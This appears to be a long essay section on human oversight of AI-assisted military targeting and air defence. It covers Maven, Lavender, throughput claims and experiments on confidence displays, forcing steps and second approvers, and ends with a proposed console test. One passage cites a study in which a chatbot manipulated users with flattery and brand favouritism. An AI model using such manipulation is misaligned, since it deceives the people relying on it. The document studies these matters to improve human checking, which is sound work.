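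An investigation's findings depend on which records survive. Crowe's first public account said Flight 655 was flying at more than 500 miles per hour, diving and outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared this with Fogarty's findings that it was flying at 400 to 475 miles per hour, climbing and inside the corridor. The ship's report to its superiors had also contradicted the tapes on altitude. Without those tapes, the crew's version might well have become the official one.

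A navy could analyse the same kind of recording from a few hundred ordinary watches to measure how often operators called up a track's data before acting on it, how often they corrected a false label and how long they took. The tapes would not show where anyone was looking, but they would provide a baseline from uneventful watches, which accident reports lack.

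## Reports from AI-assisted targeting rooms

A targeting room can approve hundreds of targets in a day, so its logs could provide the baseline of ordinary work that accident reports lack. Armed forces have published almost no such logs. The public evidence consists of demonstrations, officials' speeches and interviews with people who have used the software. It gives a fair idea of how the software works but much less information about how carefully people check its recommendations.

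### From a yellow box to a strike order

The best-documented system is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as a programme to find objects in drone video. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a single map that combines drone video, satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

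Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the software at a Palantir event. Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI* provides a transcript. Stanley turned a detection into a proposed target with "left click, right click, left click", and the target appeared on a board whose columns represent different decisions. The software then identified the best aircraft or other asset for the attack, and Stanley said the user could select an option and act on it in the same system.

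The table combines the transcript with CSIS's description. The right-hand column is inferred from the task at each step, because neither source describes what users check.

| Step | What the software does | Human input | What a person could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Draws a yellow box around a possible target and labels it | Analysts review the label | Whether the label fits the image |
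| Nomination | Adds the detection to the target board | Three clicks | Whether the object is a lawful target and worth attacking |
| Target board | Holds the target while people make decisions about it | Not stated | Depends on the column |
| Choice of asset | Ranks the options by time to strike, distance, fuel and so on | One selection | Whether the asset is available and suitable |
| Strike order | Passes on the order | At least one input | Everything above |

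That makes at least five inputs after the detection. The number is probably higher, since moving a target across the board also takes some action, and a real strike normally involves lawyers and people who estimate civilian casualties. In the transcript, Stanley never rejects a target or looks for evidence against one. This is normal for a sales event, but it means the demonstration shows only how to move a target forward.

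*Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who spent several years investigating Maven for a book. She said that the developers' own decision-making cycle had six points where a human took part. With Maven, computers were replacing the human at three of them, and at one the human was becoming a supervisor. The commander still made the final decision to strike. Her reporting on this dates from 2023 and 2024, so the division of work may have changed since.

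The last steps can also be shorter than in the demonstration. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (Rozouvan) describes an example from a Palantir representative in which the software sent a target to an aircraft's fire control computer over Link 16, and the pilot only had to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. This is a one-click recommendation in the strict sense, and the pilot may have seen less of the evidence than anyone earlier in the process. Two people approve such a strike, but the second approval adds little protection if the pilot assumes that the first person has checked everything.

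### From distrust to "accept, accept, accept"

The first users of Maven's algorithms distrusted them, the opposite of automation bias. The software examined each frame of drone video separately, so its boxes flickered on and off, and it marked far too many things. Manson told Hendrix that analysts in Somalia found this distracting and soon stopped using the software. They returned to it after a Maven specialist joined them, and during one live operation it found a person hiding in bushes whom no human had spotted. Still, the analysts' distrust was reasonable, because more than half of the software's detections at this stage were wrong, according to Kraus (2026) in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book.

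Manson's best-known account of operator behaviour, from a later stage, appears in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). She describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came round to it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets came up, with little information about why the software had flagged them. Kraus quotes the book's version, in which an officer agrees with the algorithm "in a rapid staccato".

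This is what Parasuraman and Manzey would expect from someone whose software had been right for a long time. But it is one person's recollection, and accepting detections quickly doesn't prove he was careless. An experienced targeter may need only a second to see that a box contains a tank. To judge whether he was careless, we would need to know how many of the detections were wrong and how many of those he accepted. It is also unclear from the published versions whether his click only confirmed a label before a longer review or queued the target for a strike.

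The missing explanation is the more worrying problem, because a targeter who sees only a dot and a label has nothing to check the label against. Targeters don't need to know how the software found a tank if they can see the tank themselves.

### A correct label on the wrong target

Checking a label is much easier than checking a target. Manson explains in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that Microsoft at one point found finer distinctions too hard for its algorithm and settled for two classes, people and vehicles. An operator can confirm almost instantly that a box marked "person" contains a person. But the law of war requires knowing whether the military may attack that person, which the label doesn't help determine. The algorithms have improved since, but operators could still agree with 99% of the software's labels while choosing many of the wrong targets.

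*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, describes the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men, and a third lost his right arm. The survivor said that they were farm labourers on their way home. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, so if the survivor's account is right, the error lay in deciding who was in it. The investigation does not describe what anyone checked between the detection and the order.

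Shabibi focuses mainly on Somalia, where the investigation found that civilian harm increased with the introduction of Maven and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. This is a reason to doubt promises of greater precision, but it provides little evidence about human checking. Strikes can become more harmful because of new orders, different targets or poor intelligence, and nothing in this evidence ties the harm to the design of a screen or a button. The number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that used Maven's algorithms is still classified. Maven's integration lead told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known US conflicts, so the rules for strikes need as much attention as the software.

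### Where the throughput figures come from

According to GZERO Media's summary of Manson's reporting, Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. CSIS traces the fivefold gain to an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, whom Manson quotes in her book. The official was describing a gain in speed, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. No published test supports either number.

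Processing a target is also different from striking one. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026) reports Stanley as saying that the US military used Maven in striking 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days. That averages 342 a day, or about 7% of the claimed capacity. Kraus notes that during the war in Ukraine, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps passed Ukraine about 70 possible targets on some days and a record 267 on one.

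Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* mentions a much more ambitious goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. The table converts these figures into average intervals, assuming round-the-clock work.

| Figure | Who supplied it | One every |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets processed a day | Manson | 86 seconds |
| 5,000 targets processed a day | Manson, apparently from an anonymous official | 17 seconds |
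| 13,000 targets struck in 38 days | Pentagon | 4.2 minutes |
| 1,000 decisions an hour | Vision of Humanity, as a goal | 3.6 seconds |

These intervals are for a whole organisation, so if ten people share the work at any one time, each has ten times as long. Many of the targets in Iran had probably also been on lists for months or years, so the interval between strikes is a poor guide to how long anyone spent reviewing them.

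### Twenty people and two thousand

The origin of the staffing comparison is better documented. CSIS quotes an assessment of the 18th Airborne Corps' exercises in 2023 and 2024, which found that roughly 20 people using Maven could match the performance of a targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, attribute the analysis to their own centre, CSET, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Palantir has since repeated the figure to investors, according to The Stack's *Palantir says AI means Pentagon can use 20 people instead of 2000*. The assessment compares exercises with a war, and none of these accounts gives an error rate for either cell.

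Cutting the staff by 99% may reduce the time for checking by much less than 99%. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, told an interviewer that before such software people spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If that held for the 2003 cell, its 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 people could do full-time. Twenty people who no longer have to collect data could then do a third as much analysis as before. Cukor's percentages were surely a rough guess, and he has an interest in the project's reputation, but the reasoning is sound. Stanley says staff used to copy coordinates between eight or nine separate systems, which takes effort and can introduce mistakes without helping anyone judge a target.

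The remaining third still has to stretch to any increase in output. Suppose that each of the 20 works 12 hours a day. At 1,000 targets a day, they have about 14 minutes of one person's time for each target, and at 5,000 they have just under three. (Nobody has said that a cell of this size handles 5,000.)

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, made a larger claim in a clip that Democracy Now! broadcast. He said that planning about 1,000 targets in the 2003 war had taken 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Working 12 hours a day, that person would have had about five minutes per target. The figure of 50 to 100 planners is hard to reconcile with a cell of 2,000 in the same war, although the two figures may cover different parts of the job. Five minutes could be enough to review a file that others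 had prepared well, but far too little to build one.

### Who makes the final decision

In a March 2026 statement quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, wrote that "humans will always make final decisions" about what to shoot, and that AI can cut processes from hours or days to seconds. Breaking Defense reports that Stanley made a related argument at the SCSP AI+Expo, an AI conference. He said that people and machines both make mistakes, but that a team in which the machine processes data and a human adds context and legal judgement would make far fewer.

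Critics accept that a human gives the approval but question the value of that approval. The Ukrainian AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional human rights hearing on 16 September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports her argument that the person approving often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said that faster targeting makes it hard to establish whether anyone exercised real judgement before a strike. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, put more weight on whether investigators could reconstruct a recommendation afterwards.

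Both sides could be right, since Cooper's statement is about who decides and Mysyshyn's is about whether that person was in a position to decide otherwise. US policy doesn't settle the matter. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which Manson reads as closer to requiring supervision than to promising a human in every loop.

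Measurements would help more than further statements of principle. Manson told Hendrix that the military would have to disclose how long it takes over each decision and how many sources it uses to corroborate each target. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she also asks whether people second-guess the machine or themselves first. The Pentagon has instead released figures on use. Breaking Defense reports that classified use of Maven rose by 89% from one month to the next during the Iran war, and that daily use peaked at about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Newsmax on the system's performance.

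No one has published workload scores, acceptance rates or counts of wrong recommendations from these rooms, so neither the claim that operators check properly nor the claim that they merely click has been tested. The data may well exist. Manson has heard the argument that Maven could improve accountability because it tags every piece of data, and such a system could presumably also record how long each proposal was open before someone accepted it.

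### Lavender and the 20 seconds

The most specific claim about review time comes from an investigation that the journalist Yuval Abraham published in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender, software that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. At its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except a stamp of approval. According to the article, officers mainly checked that the target was a man.

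The officers also said that a manual check of several hundred cases had found Lavender right about 90% of the time. Checking only the target's sex would catch an error only if the software had marked a woman, so every man marked by mistake would pass. Twenty seconds would be more than enough for that check, and an extra minute would help only if the officer used it to look at other evidence.

The Israeli military rejected this description. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently under its directives and international law. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also group Lavender with Maven as decision support, though they mention Lavender only in passing.

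The reply describes what the rules required, so it can't by itself refute the officers' testimony about what they did. But six anonymous officers can't show how every unit worked either, and a 20-second check at one desk might have come before or after a longer review at another. Such a longer review is less likely given that the article's sources said they did not have to examine the underlying intelligence. Later experiments by Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross weigh against the broader conclusion that Israeli personnel simply defer to machines, although participants in an experiment don't have a queue of real cases to clear. Neither the military nor its critics have released records showing how long the reviews took.

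### When the target does not set the deadline

Air defence crews have to decide before the approaching object arrives. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and waiting might have got them killed. A targeting room usually has longer, since a target such as a building will still be there the next day. Small Wars Journal (2026) quotes a description of targeting as a "very bureaucratic, large-scale doctrinal process", and the regular US cycle for planning air strikes takes 72 hours, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco.

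Some targets do move. Manson recounts that Ukrainian forces hit a Russian mobile missile launcher 18 minutes after the Americans had identified it, and that in other cases they responded within seconds of an American detection. If the launcher is about to fire, a delay can be as harmful as it is in air defence. For most targets, though, waiting risks only a missed opportunity. Signal detection theory therefore implies that a targeter should reject a proposal on weaker evidence than an air-defence operator would need.

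The time pressure in a targeting room comes largely from the number of targets commanders want to strike, so they can reduce it by adding staff or lowering that number. At 1,000 decisions an hour, a 20-second check of every proposal would keep six people busy, and a five-minute check would require 84. Extra staff would have helped the Patriot crew much less, because a decision that must be made within a minute is harder to divide among people than a list of targets.

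Longer deadlines give evidence time to go out of date. On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit a school in Minab next to a Revolutionary Guard base. Breaking Defense reports at least 175 deaths and says old intelligence was reportedly to blame. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a New York Times report that US investigators had found the United States responsible. These accounts don't establish whether Maven proposed the target. If the intelligence was old, a reviewer would have learned more from a minute with a recent image than from an hour rereading the same file.

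Targeters also get less feedback. The crew of the Gettysburg heard within minutes that they were firing at their own side. After the Barisha attack, the US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. People who choose targets from a distance may never learn that a target was wrong, so a habit of accepting proposals can go uncorrected for a long time.

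## Tests of design measures that make operators check

Operators who rarely learn that a recommendation was wrong need another reason to check the next one. Designers have tried to give them one by changing what the console displays or what operators must do before clicking. Most tests of these changes used volunteers solving puzzles on a website. They show fairly well whether a measure can work, but not how much it would help a trained crew.

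### Showing how confident the software is

Operators who know only that the software is right 90% of the time can't tell which recommendations to doubt. A confidence display shows the software's confidence next to each recommendation, as a number or a bar, and updates it as new data come in.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested the effect of showing pilots the changing confidence of a program that helps them detect and handle ice in flight. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the program's overall reliability, while the other half saw its changing confidence. Those who saw it had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, estimated the program's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working.

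This is good evidence, because the participants were professionals and a stall is a real failure of the task. But people can reverse a response only if they get a second chance. An air-defence operator can change a track's label but usually can't take back a launch, so a confidence display would probably help more with identification than with the final click to launch.

The confidence figure also has to be accurate. About 90% of the recommendations marked 90% should turn out to be correct, and a buyer can test this only with enough known outcomes. Even 300 correct recommendations in a row show, at the usual 95% level, only that the error rate is below about 1%. Software can also show high confidence when its data are false. A program reading the misaligned Iranian launcher's radar could have shown the same confidence as usual. Experiments on other decision tasks have not always found that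 confidence displays help, so a display needs to be tested in the control room where operators will use it.

### Answering before the advice appears

A cognitive forcing step interrupts quick acceptance and makes the person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. On an air-defence console, the software could hide its identification of an aircraft until the operator had entered their own.

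*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known test, with 199 online participants in the main analysis. For each pictured meal, participants tried to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI named the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others saw the suggestion only after answering first, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The table gives the results for picking the ingredient, with the three forcing steps combined.

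| | No AI | Suggestion at once | With a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, participant followed it | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong, participant correct | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions, participant correct | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Difficulty of the task, out of 5 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Complexity of the system, out of 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

The forcing steps helped people resist wrong suggestions without making the task feel harder, although participants found the system more complex. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people with a forcing step still did much worse than people who had no AI. *To Trust or to Think* reports no significant differences between the three steps. Adding a confidence figure to the plain explanation made no significant difference either.

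Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the forcing steps must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. The figures imply that participants were correct on about 72% of those questions when they saw the suggestion at once and on about 67% with a forcing step. That gap is small enough to be due to chance. If it is real, the steps reduce the total number of mistakes only when the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. If a mistake made when the AI is wrong does ten times as much harm as one made when it is right, the steps reduce total harm when the AI is wrong more than about 2.6% of the time.

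Buçinca and colleagues also found that people liked the most effective designs least, and that those who enjoy thinking hard gained most from them. Louise David and colleagues analysed more than 100 studies and found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across many kinds of task, according to Communications of the ACM. A navy can order its operators to use a console they dislike, but they may look for ways to avoid the effort, such as entering "unknown" for every aircraft to reveal the advice.

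### What the extra seconds cost

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, measured the drawbacks of having people answer before they see the AI's recommendation. In their second experiment, 316 online participants used logical rules to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens, and some saw timers on the screen. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time. In the last column, "wrong advice" includes second-best recommendations.

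| Timers | When the advice appeared | Accuracy | Time per puzzle | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | With the puzzle | 77% | 76 s | 41% |
| No | After a first answer | 79% | 79 s | 36% |
| Yes | With the puzzle | 74% | 41 s | 59% |
| Yes | After a first answer | 76% | 55 s | 44% |

Without timers, it made no significant difference whether people saw the advice immediately or answered first. With timers, people who saw the advice immediately followed significantly more of the wrong advice, and people who answered first took a third longer. In 20 minutes, those who saw the advice immediately would get through about 29 puzzles and those who answered first about 22. Since accuracy was nearly the same, the faster group would also get more puzzles right.

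An aircraft flying at 500 knots covers about two nautical miles in those 14 seconds. The delay is minor if the aircraft is still 60 miles away but serious if it is at 15. The step should therefore come early, when the track first needs a label. The cadets Kahn and colleagues tested needed only a few seconds for it, but their task was very simple.

Answering first can also lead to algorithm aversion. Swaroop and colleagues cite work suggesting that experts may pay less attention to advice after putting effort into their own answer. For example, an officer who has just labelled an aircraft an airliner may pay less attention to a warning that it has turned on a targeting radar.

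### When forcing steps fail

Later experiments are less encouraging. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes used manipulative tactics, such as flattery or favouring a brand. Participants who got no warning followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. A warning at the right moment reduced this to 53.7%. A group that got the same warning but also had to write a reply did not differ significantly from the group that got no warning. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but it does not support the idea that more effort always means better checking. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which forcing steps did not reduce the effect of biased AI advice about mental health emergencies.

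This may be because a written reply comes after the advice. Someone who has to justify a recommendation may only think of reasons why it is right, whereas someone who answers first can compare it with their own answer. The researchers suggest a similar explanation but did not test it. If a console asked "Why do you accept?", operators would probably type whatever closed the box fastest.

A forcing step can also affect how people treat recommendations that don't have one. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), some participants had to compose their own answer before they saw the AI's. When they didn't have to, they relied on the AI more, perhaps because they were glad to skip the effort. The paper recommends using forcing steps only when the AI is not highly confident. That saves time, but operators might take the absence of a step as a sign that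 a recommendation is safe.

The console should also let the operator say that the evidence is insufficient. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with AI advice become less willing to say they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and they are rewarded for accuracy. For an unidentified aircraft, "I don't know" is often the correct answer, but a console with only "accept" and "reject" buttons doesn't offer that choice. A third button, "hold", could keep the track under watch and prepare a radio call.

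### Explanations that help and explanations that reassure

An explanation usually appears as a short list of reasons beside the recommendation, as in the TADMUS evidence panel, an early example. Buçinca and colleagues report that explanations don't appear to reduce overreliance, and that some studies suggest they increase it. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, cites a finding by Steyvers and colleagues that explanations lead users to overestimate how accurate a model's answers are. Romeo and Conti's 2025 review of 35 studies of automation bias concluded that very technical or misleading explanations can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced staff.

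Explanations work better when they make checking easier. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, de Jong and colleagues asked 264 people to find the shortest path through a network and 210 people to correct short texts. Each person got a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations, which were meant to make people fill in the gaps, reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. In tasks like these, a person can check a good explanation step by step.

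An operator can check the explanation "Hostile: descending through 9,000 feet" by looking at the altitude. "Hostile: 93% match with known attack profiles" may sound more impressive, but nobody at the console can redo the match. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a paper on decision support for pilots, expresses doubt that real applications commonly meet the conditions under which explanations reduce overreliance.

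Changing the advice from an instruction to a description may help more than explaining the advice. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. Recommendations from a biased AI led both groups to call the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the AI only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions were as unbiased as they were without advice. However, a flag that has no influence when the software is wrong may not have much when it is right, and air defence operators need the correct warnings.

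### Confirmation windows and second approvers

A confirmation window asks the operator to click again before the action goes ahead. This is a good defence against slips. For example, an officer who means to engage track 7003 but selects 7033 may notice the wrong number in the window. The window does little to correct a false belief, because an operator who thinks an airliner is a fighter will still think so when asked to confirm.

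Repetition weakens even the first benefit. Vance and colleagues (2018) studied computer security warnings with brain scans, eye tracking and a field experiment. They found that people's responses faded as they saw the same warning repeatedly, and faded less if its appearance kept changing. Ko's simulated missile planner, which always answered yes, may therefore have been a fairly realistic model of an operator.

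Tesla's driver alerts are a large practical case. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recount that the driver in the first fatal US crash involving the company's Autopilot had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update with more prominent alerts, extra checks when the driver turned on the steering function, and suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Four months later, US regulators opened an investigation that covered the update. This shows that a company can add many prompts without settling whether people are paying attention, though it does not prove that the alerts failed.

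On a weapons console, a window would probably work better if the operator had to enter a fact instead of just agreeing. For example, the operator might have to select the aircraft's current altitude trend from "climbing", "level" and "descending". On the Vincennes, that would have directed someone to the altitude reading, which was the number that mattered. But designers can't know in advance which number will matter, and always having to enter the altitude trend wouldn't help with a missing identification reply.

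In theory, adding a second approver gives the largest benefit. If one person catches 80% of wrong recommendations and another independently catches 80% of the rest, they catch 96% together. If the second person reads carefully only a quarter of the time and otherwise trusts the first, they catch 84%. In Skitka's study, pairs did no better than individuals, which suggests that the lower figure is closer to the truth when the second person has other work.

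Adding approvers at identical consoles does not catch errors in the data they all share. If two of ten wrong recommendations come from a swapped track, every approver will miss those two. The second approver should therefore have a different source of information and decide before seeing the first person's answer. In Santoro and Kieras's simulation, waiting for a coordinator's approval added about a minute, which is too long for most incoming missiles but would be a small delay in striking a building that has been on a target list for a month.

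### Pacing and grouping recommendations

Pacing means controlling when recommendations appear. A console can release the next one only after the operator has dealt with the last, or hold routine ones back while an urgent one is open. Releasing recommendations one at a time seems sensible because the operators in Hallenberg and Palmgren's study missed changes that came together. But a hidden queue is also dangerous, so the console should at least show how many recommendations are waiting and when the most urgent will expire.

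The 30-second wait in *To Trust or to Think* was also a form of pacing, intended to give people time to form their own view. In a control room, it would do this only if the operator spent the wait on the track the recommendation was about, and a busy operator would more likely turn to another one.

Grouping puts related recommendations together so that the operator can check what they have in common just once. Suppose twelve proposed engagements depend on the same weather report, and each takes 20 seconds to check, including 15 seconds on the weather. Checking them separately takes four minutes, while checking them as a group takes 75 seconds. Grouping would also help with the fault in the Air Force's second DASH experiment, where several infrared weapons could all be wrong for the same reason.

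If each of the twelve recommended actions has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, clicking "accept all" has a 46% chance of approving at least one wrong action. Grouping the evidence but keeping a separate click for each action avoids this and adds about a second per action.

In targeting rooms, commanders can also limit how many recommendations enter the queue. Shereshevsky describes a proposal, developed with the lawyer Yuval Shany, to restrict AI-assisted strikes that harm civilians. Such strikes would either be allowed only against high-value targets or be presumed illegal above a fixed level of harm. The aim is to restrain destruction that would otherwise be lawful. The proposal would also shorten the queue, leaving more time for each target as long as commanders did not cut staff to match.

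### Planted errors and training

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a test in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
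|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If the researchers had tested only correct suggestions, the three groups would have looked almost identical. Experience helped a good deal when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced people got more than half of those cases wrong.

Planted errors may also keep people alert. In airport security, software already inserts images of imaginary weapons into X-rays of real bags, then tells the screener about them. Planting errors could help operators because it makes errors less rare. If one of 200 recommendations is wrong and a supervisor adds ten planted errors, 11 of 210 are wrong. When accepting a wrong recommendation is as bad as rejecting a correct one, an ideal operator without planted errors needs evidence 199 times as likely with a wrong recommendation as with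 a correct one before rejecting it. With the planted errors, that threshold falls to about 18 times. The operator will then catch more real errors but also reject more correct recommendations.

Planting test targets seems too dangerous in a live air-defence room. An operator might accept a planted target, or dismiss a real anomaly as another test. Even if the software blocked the planted order, the test would have taken up seconds that the operator might need for a real attack. The method belongs in simulators and exercises. A targeting room could plant wrong labels during early image review, provided the software removed them before anyone could nominate a target.

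Training has produced mixed results. It only partly helped Skitka's crews reject wrong recommendations. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers behind the West Point experiment, told Defense One (2026) that its results suggest training against automation bias could be effective for military personnel. This evidence is only suggestive, because the cadets were not randomly assigned to military education. For intelligence work, teaching people to argue against a recommendation looks more promising than teaching them to reason about probabilities, particularly when the evidence is ambiguous. But arguing against a recommendation takes time, and an analyst has much more time than an operator with an incoming track.

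### Where the delay should fall

Every step that makes an operator think takes seconds that the operator may need to shoot down a missile. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) addresses this by proposing mandatory human checkpoints at defined escalation thresholds and more autonomy when time is short. This is sensible, but it leaves open where to put the thresholds.

A rough calculation helps. Let q be the chance that a recommendation to fire is wrong, r the amount by which a forcing step lowers the chance of accepting a wrong one, and m the chance that the delay lets a real attacker through. If H is the harm from shooting at the wrong object and L is the loss from a successful attack, the step is worth having when:

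q × r × H > (1 − q) × m × L

This leaves out correct recommendations that the step leads operators to reject. Here r is 0.15, the difference that Swaroop and colleagues found under time pressure. For an unidentified aircraft still some way off, q might be 20% and m 1%. The step is then worthwhile if shooting at the wrong object is at least about a quarter as bad as a successful attack, which it surely is if the object could be an airliner. For a ballistic missile, q might be 0.1% and m 10%. The step is then worthwhile only if shooting at the wrong object is at least about 670 times as bad as a successful attack. The values of q and m are invented, but the contrast would remain even if they changed greatly.

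| | Ballistic missile | Unidentified aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Often a minute or less | Often several minutes |
| Useful evidence | Speed and height beyond any aircraft, a second radar | Radio call, flight schedule, change of course |
| What waiting costs | Possibly the only chance to intercept | Usually some distance |
| Reasonable design | One click, with checks done beforehand | Operator's own identification first, with a "hold" button |

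The software's label alone must not decide which column applies. A Patriot computer labelled a Tornado as a missile, and if that label also removed the forcing step, operators would check the worst misclassifications least. One-click acceptance should depend on measurements that rule out an aircraft. For example, a short-range ballistic missile can travel at 1,500 metres per second, far faster than any airliner or Tornado. A false radar track could still show such a speed, so agreement from a second radar would be valuable.

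The anti-radiation missile is the hard case because it leaves little time and can look like an aircraft. No step at the moment of firing will solve that, but a crew can prepare before the watch begins by confirming that the identification system works, loading the right codes and narrowing the classification rules. A console could require these steps at the start of a shift, when a 14-second delay would do no harm.

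The amount of friction can also depend on whether a click can be undone. Reserving a launcher is reversible, so it needs little friction. Changing a label can seem just as harmless, but the F-14 entry on the Vincennes affected the crew's later decisions. Labels based on a single brief signal could expire after a minute or two unless someone renewed them with fresh evidence.

### What US standards and policy require

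MIL-STD-1472 is the US military's general standard for fitting equipment to its users. Its 2020 revision, MIL-STD-1472H, covers areas including controls, labels, displays and software interfaces, and it binds a supplier when the contract calls for it. The standard has long favoured a confirmation step before an entry with destructive effects. This step mainly protects against slips. The standard does not set a maximum share of wrong recommendations that operators may accept, so a console could meet the standard and still encourage operators to click without checking.

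Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, is more general. The 2023 version requires realistic testing, an interface that trained operators can readily understand, clear feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The feedback requirement is directly relevant to the second Patriot accident, where the crew had apparently lost track of the firing mode.

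The directive does not require a person to approve every shot. Weapons that defend a crewed base or ship against sudden or massed attacks may select and engage targets under an operator's supervision, without the special senior review that other autonomous weapons need. In semi-autonomous weapons, software may find and rank targets and cue the operator, but the operator must select which to engage. An operator can satisfy that rule by accepting a one-click recommendation without looking at the evidence. Planning software that is not part of a weapon may fall outside the directive. The Pentagon revises both documents from time to time, so a buyer has to check which edition governs the contract.

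Since neither document sets a standard for validation, the buyer has to write one.

### A test that a buyer could run

*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) is a useful model for such tests. The researchers put 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience in an F-16 simulator, where each controlled four drones during attacks on air defences. A tablet gave every track a confidence score, and a score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could check the score by opening each drone's own sensor data. Some scores were misleading, and in some missions the researchers raised the workload by making fishing boats turn hostile.

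The one change a buyer should make to the test is to plant the same number and kind of errors at both workloads. According to the published schedule, the scores were misleading for three of ten tracks in the busy missions and eight of ten in the quiet ones. If participants made more mistakes in the quiet missions, the cause could be the misleading scores rather than the low workload.

A test of a safeguard should compare three consoles: one without recommendations, one with plain one-click acceptance, and one with the proposed safeguard. Results from the console without recommendations help show whether the advice changes anything, which the Australian Army Research Centre warns against assuming. Each operator should use all three consoles at low and high workload, in varied order, with different scenarios of similar difficulty.

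| Measure | How to take it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Seconds from appearance to click, including the slowest tenth of decisions | Slow decisions miss the deadline |
| Acceptance of planted errors | Share accepted, with console-visible errors counted separately | Operators accept errors that the evidence panel reveals |
| Rejection of correct advice | Share rejected or left until too late | The safeguard prevents fewer harms than it causes |
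| Workload | NASA-TLX after every run | Workload falls but acceptance of errors rises |
| Situation awareness | Questions about the tracks during unannounced pauses | Operators know less than with no recommendations |

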